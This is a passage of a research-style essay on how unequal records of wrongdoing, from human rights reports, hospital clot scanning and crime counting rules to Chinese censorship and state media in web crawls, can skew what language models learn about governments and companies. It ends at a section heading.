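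Coverage was mostly negative, and the most repressive countries received the most of it. Coverage did not vary systematically with press freedom, communications or links to international civil society. Cole also checked whether repressive governments drew more attention if they were democratic, but in one version of the analysis, repressive democracies got significantly less coverage in *The New York Times*.

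Cole's finding counts against any claim that open countries always look worse in foreign reporting. It has less bearing on what a country's own press and courts record. Cole notes that the method misses articles that describe abuses without using the phrase "human rights". An American reporter who writes about a beating in a Chicago police station may well call it "police brutality" and never mention human rights, but would probably use the phrase about Beijing. If so, the search would have missed much of the record that open societies produce about themselves. A language model trained on those newspapers would still learn from the Chicago story, and it might also learn to associate the words "human rights" with repressive countries.

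### A war with two sets of records

All of these studies lack a reliable count of what happened. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) used such a count for the war in Afghanistan, a military database that contained almost all insurgent attacks, and compared it with international news reports. The news was more likely to report an attack if it took place in an area with mobile phone coverage.

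Phone coverage seemed to increase insurgent violence in the news data but had no effect in the military data. Phones had made attacks easier to report, so an analyst using only the news data would have wrongly concluded that phones made attacks more common.

Weidmann also proposed a check for researchers who have no second set of records. News organisations will report an attack that kills 20 people wherever it happens, so a bias in reporting should be weaker for severe events than for minor ones. If an apparent effect is smaller for more severe events, unequal reporting probably caused some of it. Weidmann applied the check to an earlier study of phones and violence in Africa, and the effect shrank in this way.

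Events that make the news can still be reported inaccurately. Weidmann explained in Good Authority that a companion study, *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, matched military records from 2008 and 2009 with events that a Swedish research programme had extracted from international media. He compared each event's location and severity in the two sources and found more errors where there had been few observers.

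Afghanistan provides the best evidence that reporting rates can differ enough to mislead a careful analyst. But the rates there differed because of mobile phone coverage rather than censorship, and the attackers were insurgents. American and allied forces compiled the database and had good reason to log attacks on themselves. They had less reason to log their own offences, so the same comparison would be much harder to make for abuses by a government. The check on severity also fails if a government can hide a large event, as the Soviet government did at Novocherkassk.

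### When an open society cuts its own reports

Open societies do not always publish what their officials know. In February 1982, a CIA cable reported that Guatemalan army units had orders to destroy all towns and villages cooperating with the guerrillas. The State Department's public report for that year blamed both the army and the guerrillas for killing civilians, and described the army's overall conduct as improved by late in the year. The Reagan administration wanted better relations with Guatemala and expected embassies to write accordingly.

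In *Government Distortion in Independently Owned Media*, Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott (2010) compared American allies and other countries when they held seats on the UN Security Council and when they did not, because a seat makes an ally more useful. They found that during the Cold War, the State Department under-reported the abuses of allies that had strategic value. Six national American newspapers also covered those abuses less, although no censor told them to. A free press can leave out some of what its government leaves out if it relies on the government for information.

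The department's reports on Guatemala eventually improved. Human rights organisations published yearly critiques of them, and a member of Congress asked the government's auditors to investigate. The auditors found the 1989 report much franker than earlier ones, but by then the worst of the killing had been over for six years.

The reports have since shrunk again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025), a reorganisation that began in early 2025 closed most offices of the bureau that coordinates them. The edition covering 2024 came out on 12 August 2025, almost six months after the legal deadline. It no longer has dedicated sections on subjects such as fair trials, privacy, freedom of movement, freedom of assembly and the right to take part in elections. The department said it had "streamlined" the reports to make them more useful and align them more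 closely with the law's requirements and the administration's executive orders.

CBS News' *State Dept. human rights reports scale back criticism of El Salvador* describes how the new administration revised drafts of the department's human rights reports that officials had largely finished under President Biden, making them milder on El Salvador and harsher on Britain and Germany. According to WBHM's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights*, the summaries for El Salvador and Hungary both state that there were "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses". Human Rights Watch's *US Rights Report Mixes Facts, Deception, Political Spin* (2025) accused the administration of manipulating the record on certain countries. A department spokesperson defended the reports but would not discuss individual countries.

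In December 2025, when the 2024 edition was still the most recent, the Congressional Research Service described reported plans for the next one. The State Department had reportedly told embassies to cover diversity policies, gender-transition surgery among children and the prevalence of abortion. In Amnesty International USA's *Rights Groups Raise Alarm Over Reports of State Department's Restriction* (2026), campaigners objected to another reported instruction, which barred staff from using material from organisations or media outlets that promote transgender rights, racial justice or diversity programmes.

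The country reports have never covered the United States, so these cuts do not directly reduce the record of American wrongdoing. The cuts matter most for countries whose own press and courts record little, because much of what anyone can read about those countries comes from foreign governments and organisations. They can also distort scores based on the reports, since a coder who follows the text will give El Salvador a better mark for 2024 even if its prisons did not change.

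The American government has also withdrawn from outside scrutiny of its conduct. Every UN member is supposed to undergo the Universal Periodic Review, in which other governments examine its human rights record. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) reports that the United States failed to take part on 10 November 2026. This was its second failure to take part, and no country had done that twice in the review's nearly 20 years. American newspapers and courts continue to document abuses at home, so much less information is lost than under censorship. But a country can become more or less open within a few years, while the older documents remain in training corpora.

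### How far the first premise holds

A direct test of the first premise, about the share of wrongdoing that gets recorded, would need a count of government abuses in many open and censored countries that does not depend on the press or on complaints. Nobody has such a count. Truth commissions come closest, but they usually start work after a regime has fallen, and they also leave out victims whose names were never recorded.

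Open societies probably do record more of their wrongdoing than censored ones in general, but because of that gap in the evidence, the size of the difference is unknown. The claim is most convincing for routine abuse by police and prison staff. When an officer beats one person in a cell, there may never be a public record unless the authorities are open about complaints, as in Sweden. The difference is probably smaller for mass killings, which foreign organisations have more reason to investigate.

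The premise does not hold if it means that freer countries always have more written about them. Amnesty and the American newspapers paid more attention to repressive countries than to free ones, and Amnesty also paid extra attention to rich ones. But in the most closed countries, more repression may not produce more information. Clark and Sikkink note that information tends to be most plentiful where a government is repressive enough to provoke complaints but open enough for local groups to collect them. The record of a country that moves from total censorship to partial freedom may therefore grow faster than that of a country that was free all along.

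Human rights organisations and foreign correspondents can seek out abuses in countries that censor their own press, which makes up for some of the missing domestic reporting. But they cannot replace thousands of local court reports and newspaper stories about ordinary misconduct. The first premise is therefore better supported for what a country publishes about itself than for what other countries publish about it. How much it matters for a language model depends on the mix of domestic and foreign sources in the training corpus.

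## Institutions that record their own failures

American hospitals share the same courts and free press, yet their records of harm to patients can differ widely because some look harder for it than others. Blood clots after surgery are a well-studied example. A clot can form in a deep vein, usually in the leg, and may kill the patient if it travels to the lungs. Some clots cause no symptoms, so a hospital that scans only patients with a swollen leg or chest pain will miss clots that a more thorough hospital would find.

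Comparing the two hospitals by their clot rates risks surveillance bias, which means treating a difference in how hard people looked as a difference in how much harm occurred. HealthExec's *JAMA commentary* quotes two Johns Hopkins doctors, Haut and Pronovost, on this bias: "the more you look, the more you find". Scanning raises a hospital's reporting rate and therefore its recorded harm, even if the actual harm stays the same.

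### Hospitals that scan more

In *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) tested whether this bias affected a widely published measure of hospital quality. They used public data on 2,838 hospitals and Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients. Medicare is the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

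The quarter of hospitals that scanned least carried out 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000. The quarter that scanned most carried out 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots per 1,000, and the clot rate rose steadily in between. These rates are adjusted for differences in the patients' risk.

The hospitals that scanned most seem to have scanned many patients whom other hospitals would not have scanned. Dividing the figures crudely gives roughly 16 clots per 100 scans at the hospitals that scanned least and 8 at those that scanned most. If the second group had scanned more because more of its patients had symptoms, the two rates should be about the same.

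Bilimoria and colleagues also scored hospitals on features that tend to go with good care, such as accreditations. The top quarter by this score gave recommended clot-prevention treatment slightly more often than the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%), but recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients against 4.8). A patient who chose a hospital by its clot rate would have tended to avoid the hospitals that scored better on the other measures. But the score also counted size, and large hospitals may take harder cases than the risk adjustment can capture.

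Several of the same researchers later studied why some hospitals scan so much. Chung, Ju and colleagues (2014) found that the main influences were teaching status, the number of trainee doctors per bed, the malpractice climate and the local market. They concluded that mostly non-clinical factors drive scanning, which makes it less likely that the heavy scanners were only responding to more clots.

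Evidence from veterans' hospitals is more mixed. *Association Between Inpatient Surveillance and Venous Thromboembolism Rates After Hospital Discharge* (2015) covered 25,975 surgical patients at 79 hospitals. Again, hospitals that scanned more found more clots during the hospital stay. But hospitals with high clot rates during the stay also tended to have high rates between discharge and the 30th day after surgery, and heavy scanning in hospital did not significantly predict heavy scanning afterwards. Some of these hospitals therefore probably did have more clots. The link between the two clot rates was borderline statistically significant and rested on only 114 clots after discharge, but it is a reason not to dismiss every bad figure as the result of careful looking.

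The effect of scanning can be large even among patients with the same kind of injury. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* (Mohan, Guru and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of patients with severe head injuries who had received drugs to prevent clots. The share with a recorded clot ranged from 5.5% to 20.7%, depending on how intensively doctors looked. In four of the six groups of patients, doctors looked for clots only when they saw a clinical reason. One group had a routine scan around the seventh day, and another had scans twice a week. Because only two groups had routine scans, other differences between the patients could explain part of the gap.

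These figures affect hospitals' income. According to *The role of early venous duplex screening in improving patient safety indicator-12*, an American federal agency's measure of clots around the time of surgery helps to rank surgical programmes and impose financial penalties. The measure treats any clot recorded during the stay as acquired in hospital, although scans before surgery have found clots in 10% of high-risk cancer patients who had no symptoms. A hospital can improve its figure by preventing clots, but also by scanning fewer patients, which leaves some clots untreated. However, a scan on arrival can show that a patient already had a clot, so better records sometimes help the hospital.

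### Crime figures and counting rules

Sweden's openness about complaints helps to explain its poor torture scores, and the country also reports some of the highest rape figures in Europe. In *Reported and cleared rapes in Europe*, a study for the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention, Holmberg and Lewenhagen (2020) traced much of the difference to legal definitions and counting methods. Many European countries required violence for an act to count as rape. In about 40% of the rapes of women reported in Sweden in 2016, the offender used no violence but exploited a victim in a vulnerable state, such as heavy intoxication. Swedish police also record every report of rape, whereas many other forces leave out those they disbelieve. If a man rapes his partner ten times, Sweden counts ten offences and many other countries count one.

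Under German law and counting rules, Sweden would fall to about the middle of the European table. Counting rules also made Swedish police look ineffective. In 2017 Germany reported solving 80% of rape cases and Sweden 11%. Some countries count a case as solved once the police have a suspect, while Sweden waits for a prosecution. Adjusted for this and for differences in recording, the average rate between 2013 and 2017 was about 7% in both countries.

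A 2012 European survey avoided the police's counting rules by asking women directly. In Sweden, 11% said they had been raped since the age of 15, similar to the figure in nine other countries. The share was lower in southern and eastern countries such as Spain and Poland. Holmberg and Lewenhagen accept that this difference may be real, but Swedish women may also be more willing to tell an interviewer about a rape.

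Better recording can also make a country look as if it is getting worse. *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), a bulletin from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), puts police-recorded crime, excluding fraud and computer misuse, at 5.2 million offences in the year to March 2026, up from 3.6 million in the year to March 2015. ONS attributes the rise largely to better recording. Its household survey, which includes fraud and computer misuse and does not depend on police recording, showed a 14% fall in crime between 2017 and 2026.

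The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, checks how many of the crimes reported by the public reach the official figures. Its report *How effectively do the police record crime?* estimates that forces recorded 80.5% of reported crimes in 2014 and 94.8% in 2023–25. If the number of reports had stayed the same, that improvement would have raised recorded crime by about 18%. Recorded crime rose by 44%, so something else must have contributed, such as changes in police activity or in what the public reported. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the counting rules changed in 2023.

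The Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* describes how some police forces linked crime recording to performance targets, which encouraged officers to record fewer crimes. Outside inspections have since done much to make the figures more accurate, though not everywhere. Devon and Cornwall Police recorded 93.4% of reported crimes in a 2017 inspection but only 84.0% in the 2021–22 round. If the number of reports had stayed the same, this decline in recording would have lowered the force's crime figures by about a tenth.

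### Ferguson and its neighbours

In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, a suburb of St. Louis with about 21,000 residents, shot and killed Michael Brown, an 18-year-old black man. Weeks of unrest followed, and the federal government opened an inquiry. Its investigators read more than 35,000 pages of police records and interviewed hundreds of people. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* (2015) describes how police stopped people without reasonable suspicion, used excessive force and wrote tickets to raise money for the city. Black people made up 67% of the population and 93% of those arrested. One woman parked illegally once in 2007. More than seven years later, she had spent six days in jail and paid $550, and she still owed $541.

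Several neighbouring towns looked worse on some of the same measures. Governing's *Skyrocketing Court Fines Are Major Revenue Generator for Ferguson* compared 19 local governments and found that Ferguson drew 20.2% of its general revenue from fines and forfeitures, compared with 29.4% in St. John and 39.6% in St. Ann. *It's Not Just Ferguson*, a paper by the legal advocacy group ArchCity Defenders, examined six other towns. In 2014 Pagedale issued 3.1 arrest warrants for every resident, about twice Ferguson's rate. Police in Maryland Heights searched 19.2% of the black drivers they stopped, compared with 10.1% in Ferguson.

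ArchCity Defenders wanted the state to merge the county's 81 municipal courts and picked the six towns partly because its clients had had trouble there, so the towns are not a fair sample of the area. But many of the figures came from police departments' own reports to the state. The numbers for Ferguson's neighbours were therefore already public, though far less was written about them. HuffPost (2015) observed that Ferguson's council election drew national attention while hardly anyone followed the election on the same day in nearby Normandy, which had many of the same problems. A language model trained on news and commentary would probably learn much more about misconduct in Ferguson than in Pagedale.

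Federal investigations are also so rare that not having had one is weak evidence of a police department's good conduct. In *The Civil Rights Division's Pattern and Practice Police Reform Work* (2017), the Justice Department counted 69 formal investigations since 1994, in a country with more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies. It said that far more departments met its basic criteria than it could investigate, and that it gave weight to cases where reform might influence police elsewhere. One investigation found that New Orleans officers had systematically undercounted rapes, which would have made the city's police look better on that measure until someone checked.

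Exposure can also lead to reforms that make the record out of date. After the Ferguson unrest, Missouri lowered the share of revenue that towns may take from their courts and required hearings on whether people can afford their fines. *Dismantling Policing for Profit* warns that the practice remains a serious problem in the St. Louis area. Even so, a model that describes present-day Ferguson from the 2015 findings may attribute to the city practices it has since changed.

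### Companies and AI developers

A hospital that does not scan its patients does not know how many clots it has missed. A company may know about a fault and keep quiet, so its reporting rate depends on two choices:

reporting rate = share of faults found × share of found faults published

Some AI developers publish long accounts of how their models failed in testing, often in documents called system cards, while others publish little. Suppose one developer's model has 50 serious faults, and the developer finds 40 of them and publishes them all. A rival's model has 60, but the rival finds 15 and publishes 6. The first developer appears almost seven times as bad in a count of published faults, although its model has fewer faults.

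Outsiders rarely know either share for real companies. A company may publish a long list of faults that leaves out the worst ones, or a short list because its product is good. Independent testers can compare the two models more fairly by running the same tests on both, much as researchers use crime surveys to ask people in different countries the same questions.

Publishing a fault is evidence of candour, but what it shows about the company's conduct depends on the fault. Candour may go with good conduct, since a company that looks for faults has a chance to fix them. Bilimoria found that hospitals with better quality scores also had more recorded clots, which fits that idea. But it can't be relied on, because some of the high clot rates at the veterans' hospitals were probably real. A large record may not show candour either. Ferguson became well documented because federal investigators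 went there, so the city deserves little credit for openness.

Disclosure does not excuse the conduct either. Someone injured by a faulty product is hurt just as badly whether or not the manufacturer disclosed the fault. A record can even make the conduct look worse by showing that those responsible knew about the problem. In August 2013 a Ferguson council member wrote to the mayor and other officials about the lack of a community service option, which could have kept people too poor to pay their fines from "constantly being arrested". Officials kept the practices anyway. An AI developer that documents a dangerous fault and releases the model unchanged cannot claim it didn't know about the fault. If disclosure removed blame, companies could also publish trivial failures to win leniency for serious ones.

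A fair judge would therefore hold the first developer fully responsible for its 40 published faults, and allow that its rival probably has many more than six. The judge should not assume the rival is guilty, though, and should lower the estimate if there is evidence that the rival tests thoroughly and publishes what it finds.

Anyone who judges companies by counting their published failures gives them a reason to test less or publish less, just as crime targets once gave police a reason to record fewer crimes. Language models could add to that pressure if customers ask them which company to trust. But the studies of hospitals, crime and policing examined how people keep records, and none tested a language model.

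Researchers could test this directly by asking a model which of two companies has the safer product. The companies would be invented, so that the model couldn't rely on a real company's reputation. Their products would have the same number of serious faults, but the companies would differ in how much they tested and published. One version of the test would state how thoroughly each company had tested its product, and another would give only the published failures. If the model went wrong only in the second version, it could reason about disclosure but did not do so unprompted. It might also favour the company with more published failures, because training corpora contain plenty of praise for companies that admit their mistakes.

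## What censorship removes from a corpus and what else fills it

Unequal records can mislead a language model only if the inequality reaches the text that the model learns from, as the second premise claims. Four processes affect how much of it gets there:

1. Censors remove critical text or stop people from writing it.
2. Governments publish approved text in bulk.
3. Web crawlers can collect some sites but not others.
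4. Outsiders such as foreign reporters, exiles, leakers and rights groups write about what a censor suppresses.

Removal and bulk publication usually flatter a censored state, and outside documentation usually does the opposite. Blocked crawlers can work either way.

### Critical text that goes missing

Baidu Baike, the largest online encyclopedia in mainland China, requires editors to register under their real names and reviews each edit before it appears. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the June Fourth Movement, the protests that the Chinese army crushed in Beijing in 1989, they got an automatic error (*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, 2021).

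Censorship also shrinks the uncensored alternative. China has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since 2015. Yang and Roberts cite research finding that an earlier block, in 2005, reduced contributions even from people outside the mainland who could still edit, apparently because they had fewer readers to write for. By 2019 Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, so a developer who wanted more Chinese text had a good reason to choose the censored source.

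To find out what a program would learn from each encyclopedia, Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. They measured whether the words for a political idea were closer to positive words or to negative ones. They expressed the gap between the encyclopedias as an effect size, for which 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 is large. When the positive and negative words were terms from Chinese propaganda, such as stability and chaos, words for democracy were 0.50 less positive in Baike than in Wikipedia, words for collective action were 0.66 less positive, and words for the Communist Party were 1.05 more positive.

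The results for dissidents were less consistent. Their names scored 0.91 lower in Baike on the propaganda terms but 0.50 higher on a general dictionary of positive and negative words. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baike has too little text about dissidents for their names to form strong associations. Of 18 people the Party denounces, 12 had more links on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baike, even though Chinese Wikipedia was a sixteenth of the size. A model trained on a censored corpus may therefore form very weak associations with a dissident's name rather than negative ones.

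Yang and Roberts also used the two sets of embeddings to build programs that labelled news headlines as positive or negative. Overall accuracy was nearly the same with either set, but the errors differed. One program built on Baike gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the difference in errors. The study could not separate the effect of censorship from the effects of other differences between the encyclopedias, and embeddings are far simpler than today's models.

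Older Chinese web pages are disappearing too. In May 2024 the blogger He Jiayan searched the Chinese search engine Baidu for pages from 1998 to 2005 about Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, and found almost none. Censors soon removed his post about it. Censorship is only one possible cause, since companies also close old sites to save money, and pages vanish in open societies as well. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were gone ten years later. Common Crawl began collecting in 2008, so it cannot contain pages that vanished before then, but it may still hold pages that censors removed after a crawl.

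### Approved text in bulk

State media are easy to find in Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers start from. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched it for 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found text from 325 of them. This result doesn't show how much text the archive holds from these sites.

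*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of FineWeb, a pair of public training corpora drawn from Common Crawl, comes from the websites of state media. The category ranges from the BBC to Russia's RT, and the paper used an outside database's ratings of how far the government controls each outlet. State media supplied only 0.2% of Chinese-language pages and 1.0% of Russian ones, because both languages have so much other text. The shares were much larger in some smaller languages, including Uyghur (17.8%), Turkmen (8.3%) and Belarusian (7.8%). A high share does not by itself indicate censorship, since state media also supplied 7.7% of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic, all from independent broadcasters.

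Counting state text by web address misses what other sites reprint. Waight and colleagues matched wording instead, and report in Good Authority that state-produced news was 41 times more common than Chinese Wikipedia in a typical training set.

Governments also publish in English. Li and colleagues found 215,984 distinct English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. Of the 1,476 topics in those articles, more than 1,100 appeared only in the Russian ones.

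A page can be in Common Crawl without a model learning it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, tested Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it completed the rest. The model reproduced an RT article on supposed American biological weapons work in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from a covert Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Some covert Chinese sites loaded their articles with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive holds empty pages.

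### The same question in two scripts

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models answer differently when questioned in the script of a heavily censored country. Mainland China uses Simplified Chinese characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. A question can have the same wording and grammar in both scripts. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they asked seven models from American companies about subjects that are sensitive in China and, as a control, about random nouns.

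A classifier called CensorshipDetector scored the answers from 0 (uncensored) to 1 (censored). It was trained to tell Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles. In a test on news articles, those from Chinese state media averaged 0.93 and those from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* averaged 0.13. The detector classified 91% of the articles correctly.

On sensitive subjects, the detector flagged significantly more answers in Simplified than in Traditional characters for four of the seven models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two versions of Gemini. Llama showed a significant difference on random nouns too, so its result may have another cause. For the two Claude models, the detector flagged many answers in Traditional characters and almost none in Simplified.

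The researchers then asked the questions in English and told the models which script to answer in. They concluded that this reduced the bias in most models without removing it. The detector now found bias in three models, but it also found a significant difference on random nouns in four, including two of those three. A separate test for suppressed opinion, meaning more neutral answers in Simplified characters, found it in four models when the questions were in Chinese and in six when they were in English. Asking in English is therefore not a dependable way around a censored corpus. Ahmed and colleagues also warn that they know little about the models' training data, and that the two scripts differ in culture and in the amount of text available.

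### Sites that crawlers cannot collect

Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may collect. Crawlers can ignore it, but those run by Common Crawl and the main AI developers generally obey it. Many publishers now use the file to stop AI companies from taking their work without payment. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 55.4% of outlets with high ratings for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those with low ratings.

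Neither study looked at state media as such, but *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) does. This memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that leading Western newspapers use paywalls or block crawlers, while state media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China are free to read. That is a plausible explanation for why chatbots cite state media. The memo reports that 57% of chatbot answers about three international conflicts cited "state-aligned propaganda", a label assigned by FDD staff. Al Jazeera alone appeared in 52% of answers, so the result depends heavily on calling that broadcaster propaganda. The memo also measured what chatbots cited when they searched the web, not what they had learned in training.

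FineWeb gives more direct evidence about training text. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of its English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. They attribute the steep rise since 2024 to independent outlets opting out of crawlers. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Multiplying these figures shows that most of the change came from the loss of independent outlets, which shrank from about 0.22% to 0.01% of all English pages, while controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

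Private newspapers may also be supplying a smaller share of training text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that sources with high factual ratings supplied 0.46% of the text in a 2020 release of FineWeb and 0.26% in a 2025 release. Older crawls reduce the loss because they still contain pages from sites that have since blocked crawlers. Some publishers also sell access. *The Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers but block those of other AI companies, so a public corpus may be a poor guide to the text a particular company has.

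When newspapers block AI crawlers, the effect can favour either open or censored states. An American newspaper that does so keeps its investigations of both the Chinese government and the Chicago police out of the corpus. If most of its critical reporting is about its own country, blocking could make the United States look better. A censored state's record of wrongdoing shrinks most when foreign newspapers hold nearly all the evidence against it.

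### What outsiders add

Outside reporting can create a large and damning record of a government that censors its own press. In May 2022 a group of news organisations published the Xinjiang Police Files, which a hacker had taken from police computers in the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. The files included thousands of photographs of Uyghurs, many of them in detention. Foreign governments also fund reporting. Figures from Li and colleagues imply that FineWeb holds about 9.2 million English pages from American-funded broadcasters such as Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, compared with 8.3 million from Russian state media and 2.4 million from Chinese state media. The database they used reclassified these American broadcasters as state-controlled in 2025, so some of the text the study counts as state-controlled criticises governments that censor.

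Ahmed and colleagues print two ChatGPT answers about the Uyghurs that show how unevenly such reporting can appear. Asked in Traditional Chinese characters, ChatGPT described camps, surveillance and genocide. Asked in Simplified characters, it wrote mostly about festivals, music and farming, and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. ChatGPT evidently had access to the outside record in some form, but the script affected whether it used that record.

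Outsiders document open societies too, often by reusing what those societies publish about themselves. Since the late 1990s, China's State Council Information Office has answered the American government's yearly human rights reports with its own *Human Rights Record of the United States*. It covers subjects such as poverty, crime and racism, and draws on both official statistics and material from the web, some of it anecdotal. An American newspaper's story about police violence can enter a corpus a second time through Chinese state media. Filters that remove duplicates don't catch retellings, and if the newspaper blocks crawlers, the Chinese version may be the only one that gets in. American officials can document abuses in China this way only when someone has managed to record them.

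A reused charge can still be true. The journalist Fareed Zakaria complained that the report on 2010 distracted readers from its more serious charges, about Guantánamo Bay and the CIA's detention sites. DFRLab found a similar reuse of America's record in Llama 3.1 405B, which could reproduce almost verbatim a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoting a documentary for the 20th anniversary of the Iraq War.

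### Permitted criticism and burnt files

In 2011, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of Chinese social media posts before censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. The censors mostly removed posts that could help people organise, including some that supported the government. Posts that harshly criticised the state and its leaders were no more likely to disappear than others. China has tightened its controls since then, so the finding may not hold today, but a corpus from those years could contain many complaints about officials and very little about the protests that followed.

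The Chinese government publicises some wrongdoing itself. When Bo Xilai, a senior politician who had fallen from favour, stood trial for corruption in August 2013, the court posted long accounts of the hearings on social media. Zhou Yongkang, the former head of domestic security, received a life sentence in 2015 after a secret trial. In both cases the leadership decided how much the public would learn. Corruption may therefore often be reported once an official has lost protection, while torture by the same official's police goes unreported. A model could learn from such cases that Chinese officials often take bribes, or that the state punishes those who do.

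Open societies have also destroyed evidence. As Britain's colonies approached independence, the Colonial Office told their administrations not to pass on papers that might embarrass the British government. Officials burned some files, sank others at sea and shipped thousands to Britain, where the government kept them secret for decades. In 2011 it admitted that it had them, during a lawsuit by elderly Kenyans whom colonial forces had abused in the 1950s. In 2013 it agreed to pay £19.9 million to more than 5,000 claimants. The court case brought the surviving files to light, which would have been much harder in a censored state. But nobody can recover the burned files, and for about half a century the public record made Britain's conduct in Kenya look much better than it was.

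### Language and topic

Whether a censored state ends up looking good or bad in a corpus depends on how much text each process adds or removes. A simple formula shows why the result can differ between languages:

critical share = (s + o) / (s + o + a)

Suppose that English has 400 pages by outsiders criticizing a government, 100 approved pages and no domestic criticism, so 80% of the pages are critical. The country's own language has 50 pages of domestic criticism that has survived censorship, 50 pages of criticism by outsiders and 1,900 approved pages, so only 5% are critical. A model that followed the tone of its training text would condemn the government in English and praise it in the national language. Models carry some knowledge from one language to another, so the real difference would probably be smaller.

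Chatbots that search the web show a similar pattern. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, found that when AI systems cited a country's own outlets, 16.7% of the citations went to state-controlled media for questions in that country's language, compared with 6.0% for questions in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference.

Each government also writes most about the topics that suit it. In the Russian- and Ukrainian-language articles that Li and colleagues examined, Russian outlets supplied 96% of the statements about the bridge that Russia built to Crimea after annexing it. Ukrainian outlets supplied 68% of those about the Mejlis, a Crimean Tatar body that Russia has banned. A model could learn a great deal about Crimea from one side's articles and still miss the subjects that the other side stresses.

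The second premise is therefore weakest for notorious abuses that foreigners have described at length in English, such as the detentions in Xinjiang. It is strongest for routine abuses written about mainly in languages with little independent text, where the state supplies much of what a crawler can find.

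## How state-controlled media changes what models say about governments

The argument's third premise is that models do not discount state-approved text in their training data as a historian discounts a palace newspaper. If they did, even a large amount of it would do little harm. Waight and colleagues published the fullest test of this premise, a set of six studies, in *Nature* in May 2026. In three of the studies, they traced Chinese state media from the web into language models. In the other three, they asked commercial chatbots political questions in more than one language.

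### Finding scripted news in training text

Chinese newspapers can print government-written articles without labelling them. The *Nature* study identified such articles using earlier research on "scripted propaganda", meaning government-written articles that newspapers have to reprint with light changes. *Speaking with One Voice*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre, describes how the researchers used more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives to find these scripts among 11 million newspaper articles. According to *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, the vast majority of party newspapers carried at least some scripted material on 90% of days between 2012 and 2022.

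For the new work, Waight and colleagues took 530,694 articles traced to government scripts and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. They searched for both in CulturaX, a public training corpus that contains 189.5 million Chinese documents from web crawls. A program cut every document into overlapping runs of five words and compared the runs in each pair of documents:

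similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b list how often each run occurs in the two documents. The result is 0 if the documents share no runs and 1 if they contain the same runs in the same proportions. If the documents are the same length and no run repeats within either, the result is the share of runs they have in common, so the researchers' threshold of 0.2 would require a fifth of the runs to match.

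About 3.1 million documents passed, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate was far higher for political subjects, reaching 24% for keywords about plenums (meetings of the party's Central Committee). The political rates matter more than the average because a model learns little about China's leaders from text on unrelated subjects such as shopping or football.

Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer who blocked all of those known sites would still collect about 88% of the matching documents. This helps explain why Li and colleagues found a much lower share by counting web addresses.

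Matching by wording would count an exile's website that reprints a state article to rebut it, but would miss a thorough paraphrase of the same article. The often-repeated comparison, in which state text is 41 times as common as text from Chinese Wikipedia, also slightly understates Wikipedia's presence, because it counts copies of state articles anywhere on the web but leaves out copies of Wikipedia on other sites.

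### Phrases that models can finish

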